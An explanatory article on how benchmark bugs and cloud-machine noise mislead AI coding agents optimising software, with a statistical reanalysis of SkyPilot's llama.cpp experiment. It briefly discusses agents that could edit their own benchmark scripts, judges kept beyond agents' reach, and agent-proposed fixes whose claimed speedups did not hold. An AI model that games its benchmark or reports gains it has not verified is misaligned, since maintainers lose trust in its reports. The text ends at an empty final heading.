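# Benchmark bugs and noisy machines that mislead AI agents optimising software performance

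## How an AI agent finds out whether code got faster

Performance optimisation means making a program run faster or use less memory without changing its results. Programmers now hand part of this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands with little supervision. The software around the model, called the agent scaffold, supplies its tools, prompts and memory.

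An agent can seldom predict from source code alone whether an edit will make a program faster, because the effect depends on the compiler, the processor and the data. The agent therefore times the program before and after the edit and compares the results. On a rented cloud machine this comparison is often wrong, and an agent misled by it will keep edits that do nothing and discard edits that work.

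### The optimisation loop

Most agents that optimise code repeat some version of this cycle:

1. Profile the program, that is, run it under a tool that records which functions take up the time.
2. Edit the source code.
3. Build the edited code into a runnable program.
4. Check correctness with tests, since a program that skips half its work is fast and useless.
5. Time the new version on a fixed workload.
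6. Compare the result with the baseline, the unmodified version.
7. Keep the edit if the number improved, otherwise restore the earlier code, and start again.

The benchmark harness is the set of scripts and the environment used to build, run, check and time the code, though some papers use "harness" for the agent scaffold. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole cycle. Agents receive a correct but deliberately slow codebase and must design the measurements themselves, partly because a change that makes code faster on one kind of processor can make it slower on another.

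The loop drew wide attention through autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes its design. The agent may edit only one file, the training script of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and yields one number, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The version-control program Git stores every attempt, so the agent can keep a better result or return to an earlier version. Karpathy's own run completed 700 experiments in 48 hours and produced 20 genuine improvements.

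*pi-autoresearch* (davebcn87, 2026) extends this design beyond model training to any command that outputs a number, such as test duration, build time or download size. The agent edits the code, commits the change to Git, runs the experiment, logs the result, keeps or reverts the edit, and repeats this until someone interrupts it. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran a variant on Liquid, the company's template engine. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) reports about 120 automated experiments and a 53% improvement on Liquid's benchmarks, with 974 unit tests used to check correctness. Willison thinks a benchmark script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on. SkyPilot, a project for running jobs on cloud machines, applied the same loop to llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors.

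### Two places where errors enter

In *pi-autoresearch*, the agent that changes the code also writes the benchmark script that measures the change. The script runs the workload and prints lines that pair a name with a number, and whether the edit stays depends on the number. An optional second script runs tests after each successful benchmark, and a failure blocks the edit. In Karpathy's original, the agent may change the training script but is instructed to leave the evaluation file alone. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* points out that such an instruction doesn't prove that access controls enforce it.

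Researchers who score agents usually add a judge, a measuring program that the agent cannot alter or reach. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerfRace, a set of 100 optimisation tasks with such a judge. The agent can run a fixed workload on its own copy of the project any number of times. To get an official result, it submits a snapshot of its code. The judge times the snapshot in a separate container, using the judge's own copy of the workload, and checks it against extra correctness cases that the agent never sees. A correct submission scores its speedup over the unmodified project, and an incorrect one scores zero. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) also has a judge check and time every submission, so that no agent can report its own times.

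With this arrangement, timing errors can enter at two places. An error in the agent's own timing misdirects its search. The agent may make hours of edits based on one false reading, and accurate timing by the judge at the end won't improve the resulting code. An error in the judge's timing distorts the published score. In PerfRace it can also misdirect the search, because the agent receives the judge's results during the run.

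Everyday software projects rarely have an independent check on whether code got faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance fixes that agents had proposed to public code repositories. They managed to run 23 fixes that maintainers had rejected and whose descriptions reported a measurement, and the claimed gain held in 6. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the claimed gain, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the code slower. The result for rejected fixes is less reliable because it comes from a pilot with three runs per version, on workloads built mostly by agents.

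### From a handful of timings to a speedup

An agent usually measures wall-clock time, which is the real time that passes from start to finish, including any time the program spends waiting for shared hardware. Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new version's. A speedup of 1.2× means the baseline took 1.2 times as long as the new version, 1.0× means the running time did not change, and anything below 1.0× means the edit made the program slower.

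Suppose an agent times the old and the new version of a program five times each. The figures below are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Timings (seconds) | 10.1, 10.0, 12.3, 10.2, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.8, 9.5, 9.7, 9.4 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Median | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.45 | 0.07 |

An agent that had run each version only once could have measured 12.3 seconds for the old code and 9.8 for the new, and recorded a 1.26× speedup. It could equally have measured 9.9 and 9.8 seconds, and recorded a 1.01× speedup.

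The mean is the sum of the timings divided by their number, and the median is the middle value when they are sorted. The two differ for the old version because a single slow run of 12.3 seconds raises the mean but barely changes the median. The speedup is 1.09× by the means and 1.05× by the medians. The choice of summary can even change which system looks faster. According to Qi and colleagues, Georges and co-authors showed in 2007 that the slower of two Java systems can appear faster when researchers run a benchmark only a few times and report the average or the fastest run.

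The standard deviation measures how far individual runs scatter around their mean. An agent computes it by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which can be compared between long and short programs. It is 9.6% for the old version and 1.6% for the new.

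The standard error describes something else, the uncertainty of the mean itself. It equals the standard deviation *s* divided by the square root of the number of runs *n*:

SE = *s* / √*n*

The standard error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. This formula assumes that the runs are independent. The standard guide to measurement uncertainty, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM (2008)), warns that it may be inappropriate when the variations are correlated in time. If someone else's job on a busy machine slows ten consecutive runs, for example, those ten runs carry little more information than one.

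A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally fast. The Mann–Whitney U test, a common choice, uses only the order of the timings. In the example, all five new timings are faster than all five old ones. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks between two groups of five, and only one gives the new version the five fastest, so the probability is 1/252, or about 0.004. The 12.3-second run doesn't affect the result, because it would still rank last if it had taken 10.3 seconds.

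Budanaz and colleagues chose this kind of test because running times rarely follow a normal distribution. Their judge runs each version once as a warm-up, discards that run, and then times both versions repeatedly. The speedup on each input is the ratio of the two medians. The judge records it only if the test gives a probability below 0.1, and otherwise records 1.0×. Programs that finish very quickly need a further precaution because the clock has limited resolution. *SWE-Opt* (2026), another benchmark for code-optimising models, calls the program several times within each sample and sets a minimum duration for the sample.

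The agent's own checks tend to be less strict. After three experiments, *pi-autoresearch* displays a confidence score, which is the best improvement so far divided by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of the session's results from their median). It marks a score of 2 or more as "likely real". But those results come from different versions of the code, so the deviation includes real effects of the edits as well as noise. The score is also only advisory, so the agent can keep an edit that scores below 2.

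A small probability makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other causes. If the five new timings had come from a faster computer, the test would still have returned 0.004.

### What a rented machine shares

A virtual machine is a portion of a physical computer that behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines. Cloud providers rent out virtual machines by the hour. Amazon's run by default on hardware that several customers may share, according to the AWS documentation *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*.

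Cloud providers advertise processing power in virtual CPUs, and a virtual CPU is often less than a processor core. Many cores can run two threads (streams of instructions) at once, and each thread counts as one virtual CPU. AWS's *CPU options for Amazon EC2 instances* gives the example of a machine type with two cores and four virtual CPUs. If a program keeps four threads busy on that machine, the threads have to share cores and compete for their resources.

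AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that, on its current design, the hypervisor reserves whole cores and their memory for one virtual machine, and customers never share a core at the same time. This limits what other customers' programs can disturb, but the cores on a server chip typically all share its largest cache, which stores recently used data, and its connection to main memory. A noisy neighbour is another customer's program that competes for these shared parts. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, list competition for memory bandwidth among the reasons running times fluctuate, along with task scheduling, cache contents and differences between processor designs.

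The customer also has little control over which physical machine runs an instance. Even AWS's "dedicated" instances, which keep other customers off the hardware, don't let the customer choose the host, and an instance that stops and starts again may move to a different one.

Many benchmarks run their tasks in containers, which package a program with the libraries and files it needs so that each machine runs the same software. A container still uses the host machine's operating-system kernel and processor, so identical containers can run at different speeds on different processors, and sometimes one fails to run at all. Chen and colleagues replayed human-written optimisations from three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, all with 64 virtual CPUs and 256 GB of memory. One task failed because it relied on an instruction that not all the processors supported.

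### Noise, shift and bug

Wrong timings have three kinds of cause, and each calls for a different remedy.

Random noise is variation between repeated runs of the same code on the same machine. For example, an agent might time unchanged code twice and get 10.0 and then 10.8 seconds because another program on the machine was saturating the memory connection during the second run. The agent can check whether such a difference is noise by seeing if it shrinks with more runs. This one would shrink, because fast and slow spells mostly cancel out over fifty runs spread across the day.

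A systematic shift is a lasting change in measured speed that the intended improvement did not cause. Suppose an agent times the baseline on Monday at 10.0 seconds. Overnight, the virtual machine restarts on a newer processor, and on Tuesday the edited code takes 9.0 seconds. A hundred repetitions give the same result, so the agent records a 1.11× speedup. To check it, the agent runs Monday's code on Tuesday's machine. That also takes 9.0 seconds, so the speedup came from the processor, not the edit. This check can miss shifts caused by the program's layout in memory, which an edit can change on any machine.

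The third cause is a bug in the benchmark harness. Suppose the script is meant to run the program on ten million records but misspells the option that sets the number of records. The program ignores the unknown option and processes its default of one thousand. An edit that would save a fifth of the time on large inputs then shows no speedup (1.00×) on every run and every machine, so the agent discards it. Only correcting the script changes the result, and that change identifies this kind of error.

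The environment around the script can fail in the same way. The O'Reilly article describes an overnight autoresearch run in which a linter, a tool that automatically tidies code, kept changing one training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file. The agent compared versions in Git but never checked the file as it was when the experiment ran. Its results stayed plausible, and it used about four hours of computing on experiments with a setting it had not chosen. The run measured model quality, but a timing loop can also run code that differs from what the agent wrote.

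The JCGM guide makes much the same distinctions for measurement in general. More observations usually reduce random error, and a correction can compensate for a systematic effect once someone has recognised it. Measures of uncertainty do not cover "blunders" in recording or analysing data, and small blunders can pass for random variation. A small standard error is therefore no evidence that the script works.

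According to the guide, a random component in one measurement can become a systematic one in another. This can happen on cloud machines. If an agent times both versions on many freshly rented machines, differences between the machines add random noise, which averaging reduces. If it times the baseline once on one machine and every later edit on a second, the difference between the machines biases every comparison in the same direction, and repeating the timings on those two machines won't reveal the bias.

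## A worked example: an agent speeding up llama.cpp on rented machines

In April 2026 SkyPilot published an account of its llama.cpp experiment, including the measurements that went wrong. Its staff gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four virtual machines from AWS and told it to make llama.cpp faster on ordinary processors. In about three hours the agent ran more than 30 experiments and kept five changes. Renting the machines cost about $20 and using the model about $9. SkyPilot reported that text generation became 15% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM one.

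SkyPilot has a commercial interest in this result, because the agent used its software to start the machines and distribute the experiments. The code has long been free, but the company also sells a paid version, according to SiliconANGLE. *SkyPilot, from Databricks’ cofounder, raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI* (Lazarus, 2026) covers its public launch in July.

### What the agent did

The agent tested llama.cpp with TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and measured speed in tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The prompt processing test measures how fast the program reads a 512-token prompt, and the text generation test measures how fast it writes 128 tokens one after another. The project's own benchmark program, llama-bench, ran each test five times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

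The experiments started on four x86 machines with Intel Xeon processors. The agent later rented machines with Amazon's ARM-based Graviton3 processor to see whether the changes also worked there. Both types of machine have eight virtual CPUs.

The agent followed the pi-autoresearch loop and wrote its own benchmark script. Each experiment took about five minutes, two to build the program and three to time it, and the agent ran four at once, one per machine. Its first ideas were small edits to the matrix multiplication code, with measured effects of +0.8%, +0.9%, +0.6% and −2.8%. SkyPilot attributed all four to noise. The agent concluded that memory bandwidth limited text generation, then read research papers and studied competing versions of llama.cpp.

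Four of the five changes the agent kept are fusions, which combine several passes over the same data into one. For example, one step originally copied a row of numbers, scaled it, and added a second row to it in separate passes. The new code does all three in a single pass. The fifth change divides one conversion step differently among the threads.

SkyPilot credits the largest gain to a fusion inside flash attention, an existing llama.cpp option that computes the model's attention step in small blocks. The agent also kept a fusion whose own effect was within noise. SkyPilot says it was kept because it combines well with the flash attention change and makes text generation speed vary less.

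### What went wrong with the measurements

The agent's script reported 14 tokens per second for text generation when the real figure was 52. In llama-bench's structured output, the fields `n_prompt` and `n_gen` identify which test a result belongs to, but the script looked for a field name that didn't exist. Several experiments ran against a wrong baseline before anyone caught the bug. SkyPilot thinks a person could have made the same mistake, but would probably have noticed the implausibly low number sooner.

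The agent instructions that SkyPilot published with the experiment now address this bug. Before the first experiment, the agent must run its script by hand and compare the output with what the benchmark program prints. After that check, it may not change the script. This rule stops the agent from raising its score by editing the script, but any bug it misses during the check will remain.

The benchmark also skipped code that the agent was trying to improve at first. llama-bench leaves flash attention off by default, so edits to that routine could not affect the result. The agent realised this partway through the run and turned the option on.

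Noise caused further errors. Results on the shared machines varied by up to 30% between runs, which SkyPilot attributes to other tenants' workloads. One experiment, exp-08, seemed to improve performance by 2.1%, but when the agent measured the baseline again, the difference was within noise. One of the four machines, VM-02, was consistently noisier than the others.

SkyPilot recommends trusting only results whose standard deviation is below 2% of the mean. It also recommends replacing noisy machines, since a new virtual machine often lands on a quieter host. Under the published instructions, the agent should replace a machine once the deviation exceeds 5%. Before keeping any change, the agent must also time both versions on one quiet machine, building each from scratch because files left over from an earlier experiment can produce a program that mixes old and new code. When hopechong (2026)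 presented the experiment on Hacker News in *Research-Driven Agents*, one reader took the 30% figure as a reason to use local hardware whenever possible.

The 2% rule removes the noisiest results, but it can't confirm a small gain. If both versions have a standard deviation of exactly 2% and the agent runs each five times, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3%, and a gain would have to exceed about 2.9% to be significant at the 5% level. A 2.1% improvement like exp-08's could meet the rule and still be noise.

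### Whether the headline met the rule

For the final comparison, SkyPilot built both versions from scratch, turned on flash attention in both, and ran each test five times. The table shows its results in tokens per second. The last column, calculated from those results, gives each standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Test | Baseline | Optimised | Change | Deviation, baseline / optimised |
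|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, x86 | 41.37 ± 19.24 | 47.62 ± 0.59 | +15.1% | 46.5% / 1.2% |
| Text generation, ARM | 94.07 ± 19.87 | 98.77 ± 2.59 | +5.0% | 21.1% / 2.6% |
| Prompt processing, x86 | 241.24 ± 2.24 | 244.22 ± 1.78 | +1.2% | 0.9% / 0.7% |
| Prompt processing, ARM | 292.99 ± 2.47 | 298.56 ± 4.28 | +1.9% | 0.8% / 1.4% |

All four prompt-processing figures meet the 2% rule, but only one of the four text-generation figures does, the one for the optimised version on x86. The text-generation baseline on x86 is more than 20 times over the 2% limit. Both text-generation baselines exceed the 5% limit at which the instructions tell an agent to replace the machine.

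The standard error of the difference shows how much the x86 text-generation result could owe to chance. It combines the uncertainty of the two means:

SE = √(19.24²/5 + 0.59²/5) ≈ 8.6

The optimised version was 6.25 tokens per second faster. Dividing that by the standard error gives a *t* value of about 0.7. With five runs each and such unequal standard deviations, *t* would have to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two versions were equally fast, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18 tokens per second slower to 30 faster.

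This test assumes that speeds are roughly normally distributed, but a baseline deviation of 19 on a mean of 41 suggests that they were not.

### One slow run could explain the gain

SkyPilot's post gives only means and standard deviations, so this is a reconstruction. Suppose four baseline runs had the same speed and the fifth was much slower. If the four lie a distance *d* above the mean, the slow one must lie 4*d* below it, and the squared distances add up to 20*d*². llama-bench divides this sum by the number of runs minus one, as it has since llama.cpp's *llama : add benchmark example*, the change that introduced the program. The standard deviation is therefore √(20*d*²/4), or *d*√5. Setting this equal to the reported 19.24 gives *d* ≈ 8.6.

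The four normal runs would then have reached 50.0 tokens per second and the slow one 7.0. These numbers reproduce the published mean and deviation to within rounding. Their median is 50.0, while the median of the optimised runs must be within about 0.5 of their mean of 47.6. Judged by the median, the agent's changes would have made text generation about 5% slower.

Other sets of five runs fit the same figures. Three runs near 55 and two near 20 would fit, and the baseline's median would again be higher than the optimised version's. Five evenly spaced runs from 17 to 66 would also fit, but their median of 41 would favour the optimised version. Both alternatives require baseline runs faster than any other text-generation speed that SkyPilot reports on x86. The highest of those speeds is 52 tokens per second, which the faulty script misreported as 14. If no baseline run was faster than 52, the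 slowest must have been between 7.0 and 7.6 and the median at least 47.8, which would leave almost no room for a gain.

Another measurement in the post points to a normal speed near 50 tokens per second. Before the flash attention work, the agent compared the first three changes with the original code on one machine, with flash attention off. The original code generated 48.90 ± 0.50 tokens per second, slightly faster than the final optimised version with flash attention on, though the two figures may come from different machines.

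Generating 128 tokens takes 2.6 seconds at 50 tokens per second and about 18 seconds at 7. A single disturbance of about 16 seconds during the baseline test could therefore have produced the whole 15% gain.

That slowdown is well beyond the 30% that SkyPilot attributes to neighbours, and its cause may have been inside the virtual machine. The Intel machine type has four physical cores with two threads each, according to a hardware listing on OpenBenchmarking, *2412053-NE-C6I2XLARG33*. llama-bench ran with eight threads, leaving no processor thread free for anything else. llama.cpp's guide *Token generation performance troubleshooting* warns that too many threads can make text generation extremely slow and recommends one per physical core.

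A single slow baseline run could also explain the ARM result. The optimised version's mean was 4.7 tokens per second higher than the baseline's, with a standard error of about 9.0, so *t* is about 0.5. Four runs at 103 tokens per second and one at 59 would give the baseline's mean and standard deviation. The baseline's median would then be 103, which is higher than the optimised version's mean of 98.8. At these speeds, the slow run would have taken only about one second longer than the others.

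### How large a gain was possible

The agent's profile of the program gives a separate reason to doubt the 15%. Matrix multiplication took up about 95% of the running time, and all five changes affected only the remainder. Even if the agent had eliminated the other 5%, the program would have run only about 5% faster (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). A 15.1% gain requires removing at least 13% of the running time.

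The 95% figure is approximate, and SkyPilot doesn't break it down by test. SkyPilot also argues that attention takes a larger share of the time during text generation, which would raise the limit there. Even so, the share outside matrix multiplication would have to be more than twice the share in the profile, and the changes would have to remove nearly all of it.

The prompt-processing gains are within the 5% limit and have much better statistical support, because the deviations are small. The standard error is 1.3 tokens per second on x86 and 2.2 on ARM, which gives *t* values of 2.3 and 2.5, both close to the 5% significance threshold. The earlier test of the first three changes provides stronger evidence. Prompt processing rose from 210.65 ± 0.64 to 215.97 ± 1.52 tokens per second, a 2.5% gain with a *t* value of about 7, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Text generation in the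 same test rose by only 0.9%, with a *t* value of about 1.5.

The agent therefore probably made prompt processing one to three per cent faster. But the headline 15% figure came from text generation, and the introduction to the published instructions repeats it without mentioning the noise.

### SkyPilot's defence of the result

In the post, SkyPilot warns readers not to rely on the exact percentages, because the machines were shared and each test had only five repetitions. SkyPilot is still confident that the improvement is real, since it appeared on both processor families and on several machines.

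For text generation, this is weak support. If the changes had no effect and each comparison was equally likely to favour either version, both would favour the new code one time in four. The post also includes only one final comparison per processor family, so readers can't check how consistent the other machines were. The argument is stronger for prompt processing, where all three published comparisons show a gain and none has a large deviation.

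SkyPilot also attributes the difference in variation to the changes. On x86 the deviation fell from 19.24 to 0.59. SkyPilot's explanation is that the original code writes intermediate results to memory, and these displace useful data from the processor's cache. The fused code skips those writes, so its speed should be more predictable. If that is right, the slow baseline runs come from a weakness in the old code, and it would be wrong to discard them as outliers.

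This hypothesis is reasonable, and it is somewhat supported by the large deviation appearing in the baseline on both processor families. But the original code makes those extra writes on every run, so they should slow all five runs by similar amounts, and they don't easily explain why one run had a seventh of the normal speed. The same build was steady in prompt processing, with a deviation below 1% on both processors. A brief disturbance during the text-generation test would explain both observations.

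The order of the runs may matter too. The published procedure times all the optimised runs first, then rebuilds the old code and times that. If the final comparison followed this order, a disturbance late in the session would have affected only the baseline.

Data that SkyPilot may still have could settle much of this. The agent's script read llama-bench's structured output, which, according to the llama.cpp manual, includes the speed of each repetition. If the five baseline values include one near 7 and four near 50, the 15% gain comes from that one slow run.

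Testing whether the fused code is steadier would take new measurements. SkyPilot could alternate the two versions many times on several quiet machines and count the slow runs of each. If only the old code kept having slow runs, the cache explanation would become much more plausible. The same measurements would also show whether the fused code is faster, because a real 15% gain would be hard to miss on a quiet machine. Even if both versions only just met the 2% rule, five runs of each would put the gain at about 12 times its standard error.

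## Random variation on shared processors

Several physical causes could explain the slow baseline run that may have produced SkyPilot's 15% gain. How much each one slows a program depends on what the program spends its time on. A compute-bound program, such as a loop that multiplies numbers, runs as fast as the processor can execute its instructions. A memory-bound program, such as llama.cpp generating text, spends much of its time waiting for data from main memory.

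### Competition for the processor

Some cloud providers put more virtual CPUs on a machine than its processor can run at once, so the hypervisor makes them take turns. While a virtual machine waits, its programs pause, but wall-clock time keeps accumulating. Linux reports the lost time as "steal". Steal slows both compute-bound and memory-bound programs, often in bursts, because it depends on when other customers are busy. Amazon machines with reserved cores should have little steal.

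Two threads on one core compete for its arithmetic units and private caches. Compute-bound code usually slows down the most because it uses the arithmetic units almost constantly. Memory-bound code leaves those units idle while it waits for data, but the other thread can evict that code's data from the cache.

The effect is hard to predict for a particular program. In *Variability-Guided Performance Optimization* (2026), Frachtenberg, Mittal and colleagues ran programs 200 to 1,000 times each on dedicated servers, which they shared with no other customers. Turning off the second thread on every core of one Intel server cut the standard deviation of running time by 35% for LavaMD, a particle simulation, and hardly changed its mean. For lbm, a fluid simulation, it raised the standard deviation by 10%, although the program ran 2.6% faster on average. The researchers chose programs that varied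 in interesting ways and that their method could steady, so these figures don't describe typical software.

Clock frequency also changes during a run. A processor speeds up its clock when few cores are busy and the chip is cool, and slows it down when the chip gets hot or draws too much power. Another program can therefore slow a benchmark without sharing its core, by keeping the rest of the chip busy. Compute-bound code slows roughly in proportion to the clock, while memory-bound code slows less because main memory's speed doesn't depend on the core's clock.

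Heat makes successive runs depend on each other. When Frachtenberg and colleagues generated images repeatedly on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip warmed up and later runs were slower. A five-second pause between runs removed the slow group of timings. An agent that timed all its baseline runs before its runs of the new code would have blamed the new code for a slowdown caused by heat.

### Competition for memory

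When one program fills the shared last-level cache (the chip's largest) with its own data, other programs on the chip have to fetch more from main memory, which takes several times as long. If one program saturates the connection to main memory, every fetch has to queue. Both can severely slow memory-bound code but have little effect on code whose data fit in a core's private caches.

A program can have this problem even when no other program is sharing the processor, because its own threads compete with each other. LavaMD's coefficient of variation fell by 91% when Frachtenberg and colleagues moved the program from an AMD server to an Intel one with larger private caches. The servers also differed in other ways, so cache size may not explain the whole drop.

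The placement of data in memory also makes running times vary. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a small cache of recent translations. In 200 runs of a matrix multiplication that averaged about 0.65 seconds, the slow runs tended to have many misses in this cache. Using a different memory allocator, the library that assigns memory to a program, reduced the misses. The 95th-percentile running time fell by about 21%, but the fast runs almost didn't change.

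### Interruptions, sleep and cold starts

The operating system regularly interrupts a program to run something else on its core. The program loses that time, and it may then resume on another core whose caches hold none of its data. Such a move slows memory-bound code more than other code. Frachtenberg and colleagues found that slow runs of the compression program 7z were interrupted more often than the rest. Tying the program to one core cut the standard deviation of its running time by 84%, but the mean by only 0.5%.

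The number of interruptions itself varies. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) checks agents' claimed speedups with measurements from inside the operating-system kernel. In its validation tests, the only signal that failed was the number of switches between threads competing for a lock, because the count changed from run to run.

Programs that use a disk or network also wait for devices that other customers may share. A file read can take far longer if the operating system no longer has the file in memory. Even so, engineers at the database company MongoDB found that most of the noise in their write-heavy tests came from sources other than the disk.

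MongoDB's *Repeatable Performance Tests* (2019) describes the experiment, which followed a move to more stable disks. The engineers changed processor settings one at a time on Amazon machines and ran their tests "5x5 times" for each configuration. The settings kept idle cores awake, fixed the clock frequency, turned off the second thread on each core, and confined the database to one of the machine's two processors. The changes had a large effect on tests that did a lot of input and output, although the company had expected them to help compute-bound tests most.

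MongoDB attributes this to threads that wait or sleep. An idle core enters a power-saving state and takes a moment to wake up. A loop that multiplies numbers keeps its core busy, but a database thread may wait for a disk or a network message thousands of times a second and be delayed each time. The steadier configuration was slower in some tests because it used fewer cores. MongoDB accepted this because it wanted repeatable results more than maximum speed.

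The first runs of a program are often slower than later ones. The system has to load the program from disk and fill the caches, and languages such as Java compile frequently used code while the program runs. If an agent times the old version first and the new one second without a warm-up, the old version's time includes more of this work, so the new one looks faster. *Below the Stopwatch* therefore runs each version three times before it starts timing.

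### Why short benchmarks suffer most

Some disturbances add a fixed delay and others slow the whole run by a percentage. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, combine the two in one equation:

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + fixed noise

A slower clock or a crowded cache mostly adds noise proportional to a program's running time, while a delayed start or a brief interruption adds a fixed amount. Suppose a disturbance slows a program by 5% and delays it by 50 milliseconds. A 10-second program then takes 10.55 seconds, which is 5.5% too long, and a 0.1-second program takes 0.155 seconds, which is 55% too long.

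Many coding benchmarks use very short tests. Chambon and colleagues trained models on competitive-programming problems whose original tests took 88 milliseconds on average. They estimated the possible fixed noise from a 53-millisecond offset between two states of their own test servers. A delay of that size would make up at least half the measured time in 76% of test runs on LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems. Larger inputs reduce the relative size of fixed noise, but not of proportional noise.

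### A floor and a long tail

Nearly all these disturbances make a program slower. For a given input and clock speed, a program needs a minimum time to do its work, even on an otherwise idle machine. Other workloads on the processor and interruptions can delay it for any length of time, so repeated timings tend to cluster just above the minimum, with a long tail of slow runs.

The minimum run time isn't completely fixed, since a brief boost in clock speed can lower it. Frachtenberg and colleagues timed a trivial program that adds one to each of ten million numbers, running it 1,000 times on an otherwise idle server. The standard deviation was only 0.4% of the mean, but a few runs were unusually fast. Other programs' run times fell into two or more separate clusters, for example when threads ran near their data in some runs but not in others.

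The distribution of run times affects which summary an agent should trust. Suppose a program normally takes 10 seconds, but a disturbance sometimes adds 3. The table gives the probability that the disturbance changes each summary of five independent runs.

| Summary of five runs | One run in ten disturbed | Four runs in ten disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 41% | 92% |
| Median | 0.9% | 32% |
| Minimum | 0.001% | 1% |

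The median of five runs is slow only when at least three of them are slow. This makes it reliable when disturbances are rare, but on a busy machine, where slow runs are common, it can jump between the fast and slow clusters. The minimum is unaffected unless all five runs are slow.

The minimum running time is often the best measure for a compute-bound program with a fixed input, but it discards information about slow runs, which may be what a change improves. On the AMD server, Frachtenberg and colleagues found that LavaMD's timings formed a fast and a slow cluster. When they turned off a Linux feature that moves threads and data between the machine's two processors, the slow cluster merged into the fast one and the mean running time fell by 12%. The fast cluster stayed where it was, so an agent that compared minimums would have seen almost no gain.

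SkyPilot attributes its result to the new code being steadier, which would be an improvement of this kind. Comparing minimums could not show whether that explanation is right.

The minimum run time also tends to fall as the number of runs grows. If an agent runs the baseline 5 times and its preferred edit 20 times, the edit has more chances to produce an unusually fast run. Using equal numbers of runs removes this advantage, but one unusually fast run can still decide the comparison.

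### How large the variation is

GitHub rents out virtual machines that test code automatically whenever a developer changes it. *Benchmarks in CI* (Pastel, 2025) measured their noise with the benchmark suites of four open-source projects: Turbopack, Ruff, uv and Reflex. Pastel ran each suite 100 times, each on a different machine, and found an overall coefficient of variation of 2.66%. On machines from Pastel's company, CodSpeed, the figure was 0.56%.

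CodSpeed sells access to those machines, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neighbours. GitHub's machines had four virtual CPUs on an x86 processor. CodSpeed's were whole 16-core ARM computers without a hypervisor. They were tuned for stability and cost four times as much per minute. Both figures also include differences between individual machines, so they may overstate the noise an agent would encounter if it stayed on one.

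Pastel then calculated how often unchanged code would trigger an alert for a 2% change in speed. If timings follow a normal distribution, the probability is

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(threshold / CV)]

where CV is the coefficient of variation and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For GitHub's machines, the threshold is 2/2.66 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability is 45%. Keeping false alerts to 1% would require a threshold of about 7%. On CodSpeed's machines, a 2% threshold would give false alerts only 0.04% of the time.

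The calculation is optimistic because it compares one result with an exactly known mean. An agent that runs each version once has noise in both results, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 2.66% ≈ 3.8%, and the probability of a false difference above 2% rises to about 60%. The 0.04% figure also assumes that running times follow a normal distribution even far from the mean, but they often have a long tail.

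MongoDB reported a different measure, the gap between the slowest and fastest run divided by the median. With all the processor settings applied, its database tests stayed at about 5%. That is higher than the figure for GitHub's machines, but the two aren't directly comparable because a range grows with the number of runs. If the noise was normally distributed and the range covered 25 runs, 5% corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 1.3%. The experiment used Amazon machine types that predate Amazon's current hypervisor, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

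Careful isolation still leaves some noise. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 32 scientific programs, giving each program four or eight physical cores to itself during scoring. The judge also alternates between the old and new versions. When the researchers submitted the unmodified programs as if an agent had optimised them, 29 of the 32 had measured speedups within 2.5% of the correct value, 1.0×. The other three appeared to be 5.7% to 7.7% slower, although their code had not changed. In a separate test, the researchers scored agents' finished programs repeatedly, and a typical program's speedup had a coefficient of variation of about 3%. Some of that variation may come from the inputs, since many tasks generate new ones for each scoring.

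*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on language models that optimise code, reported a much larger figure. It compared 500 pairs of identical programs using Hyperfine, a popular timing tool. The mean "speedup" was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. The 1.91× is often misquoted. Chambon and colleagues, for example, cite it without mentioning that it describes only the top 5%.

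Part of the 1.12× comes from averaging ratios. Suppose each copy takes either 1 or 2 seconds with equal probability. The four possible ratios, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, have a mean of 1.125, although neither copy is faster. But noise that affects both copies equally can't account for the published numbers. If the mean ratio is *m*, such noise gives the ratios a standard deviation of at least √(*m*² − 1), which is about 0.50 for 1.12, well above the reported 0.36. Perhaps the copies labelled "slow" did run slower, for instance because they ran first with cold caches. Or the paper may have counted apparent slowdowns as 1.0× in the average, as it does when it scores models.

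Shypula and colleagues also found that CodeNet, a public collection of programming-contest entries, contained two identical programs whose recorded running times implied a 2.44× speedup. They labelled their dataset using a processor simulator instead of real hardware.

### Agents as each other's noisy neighbours

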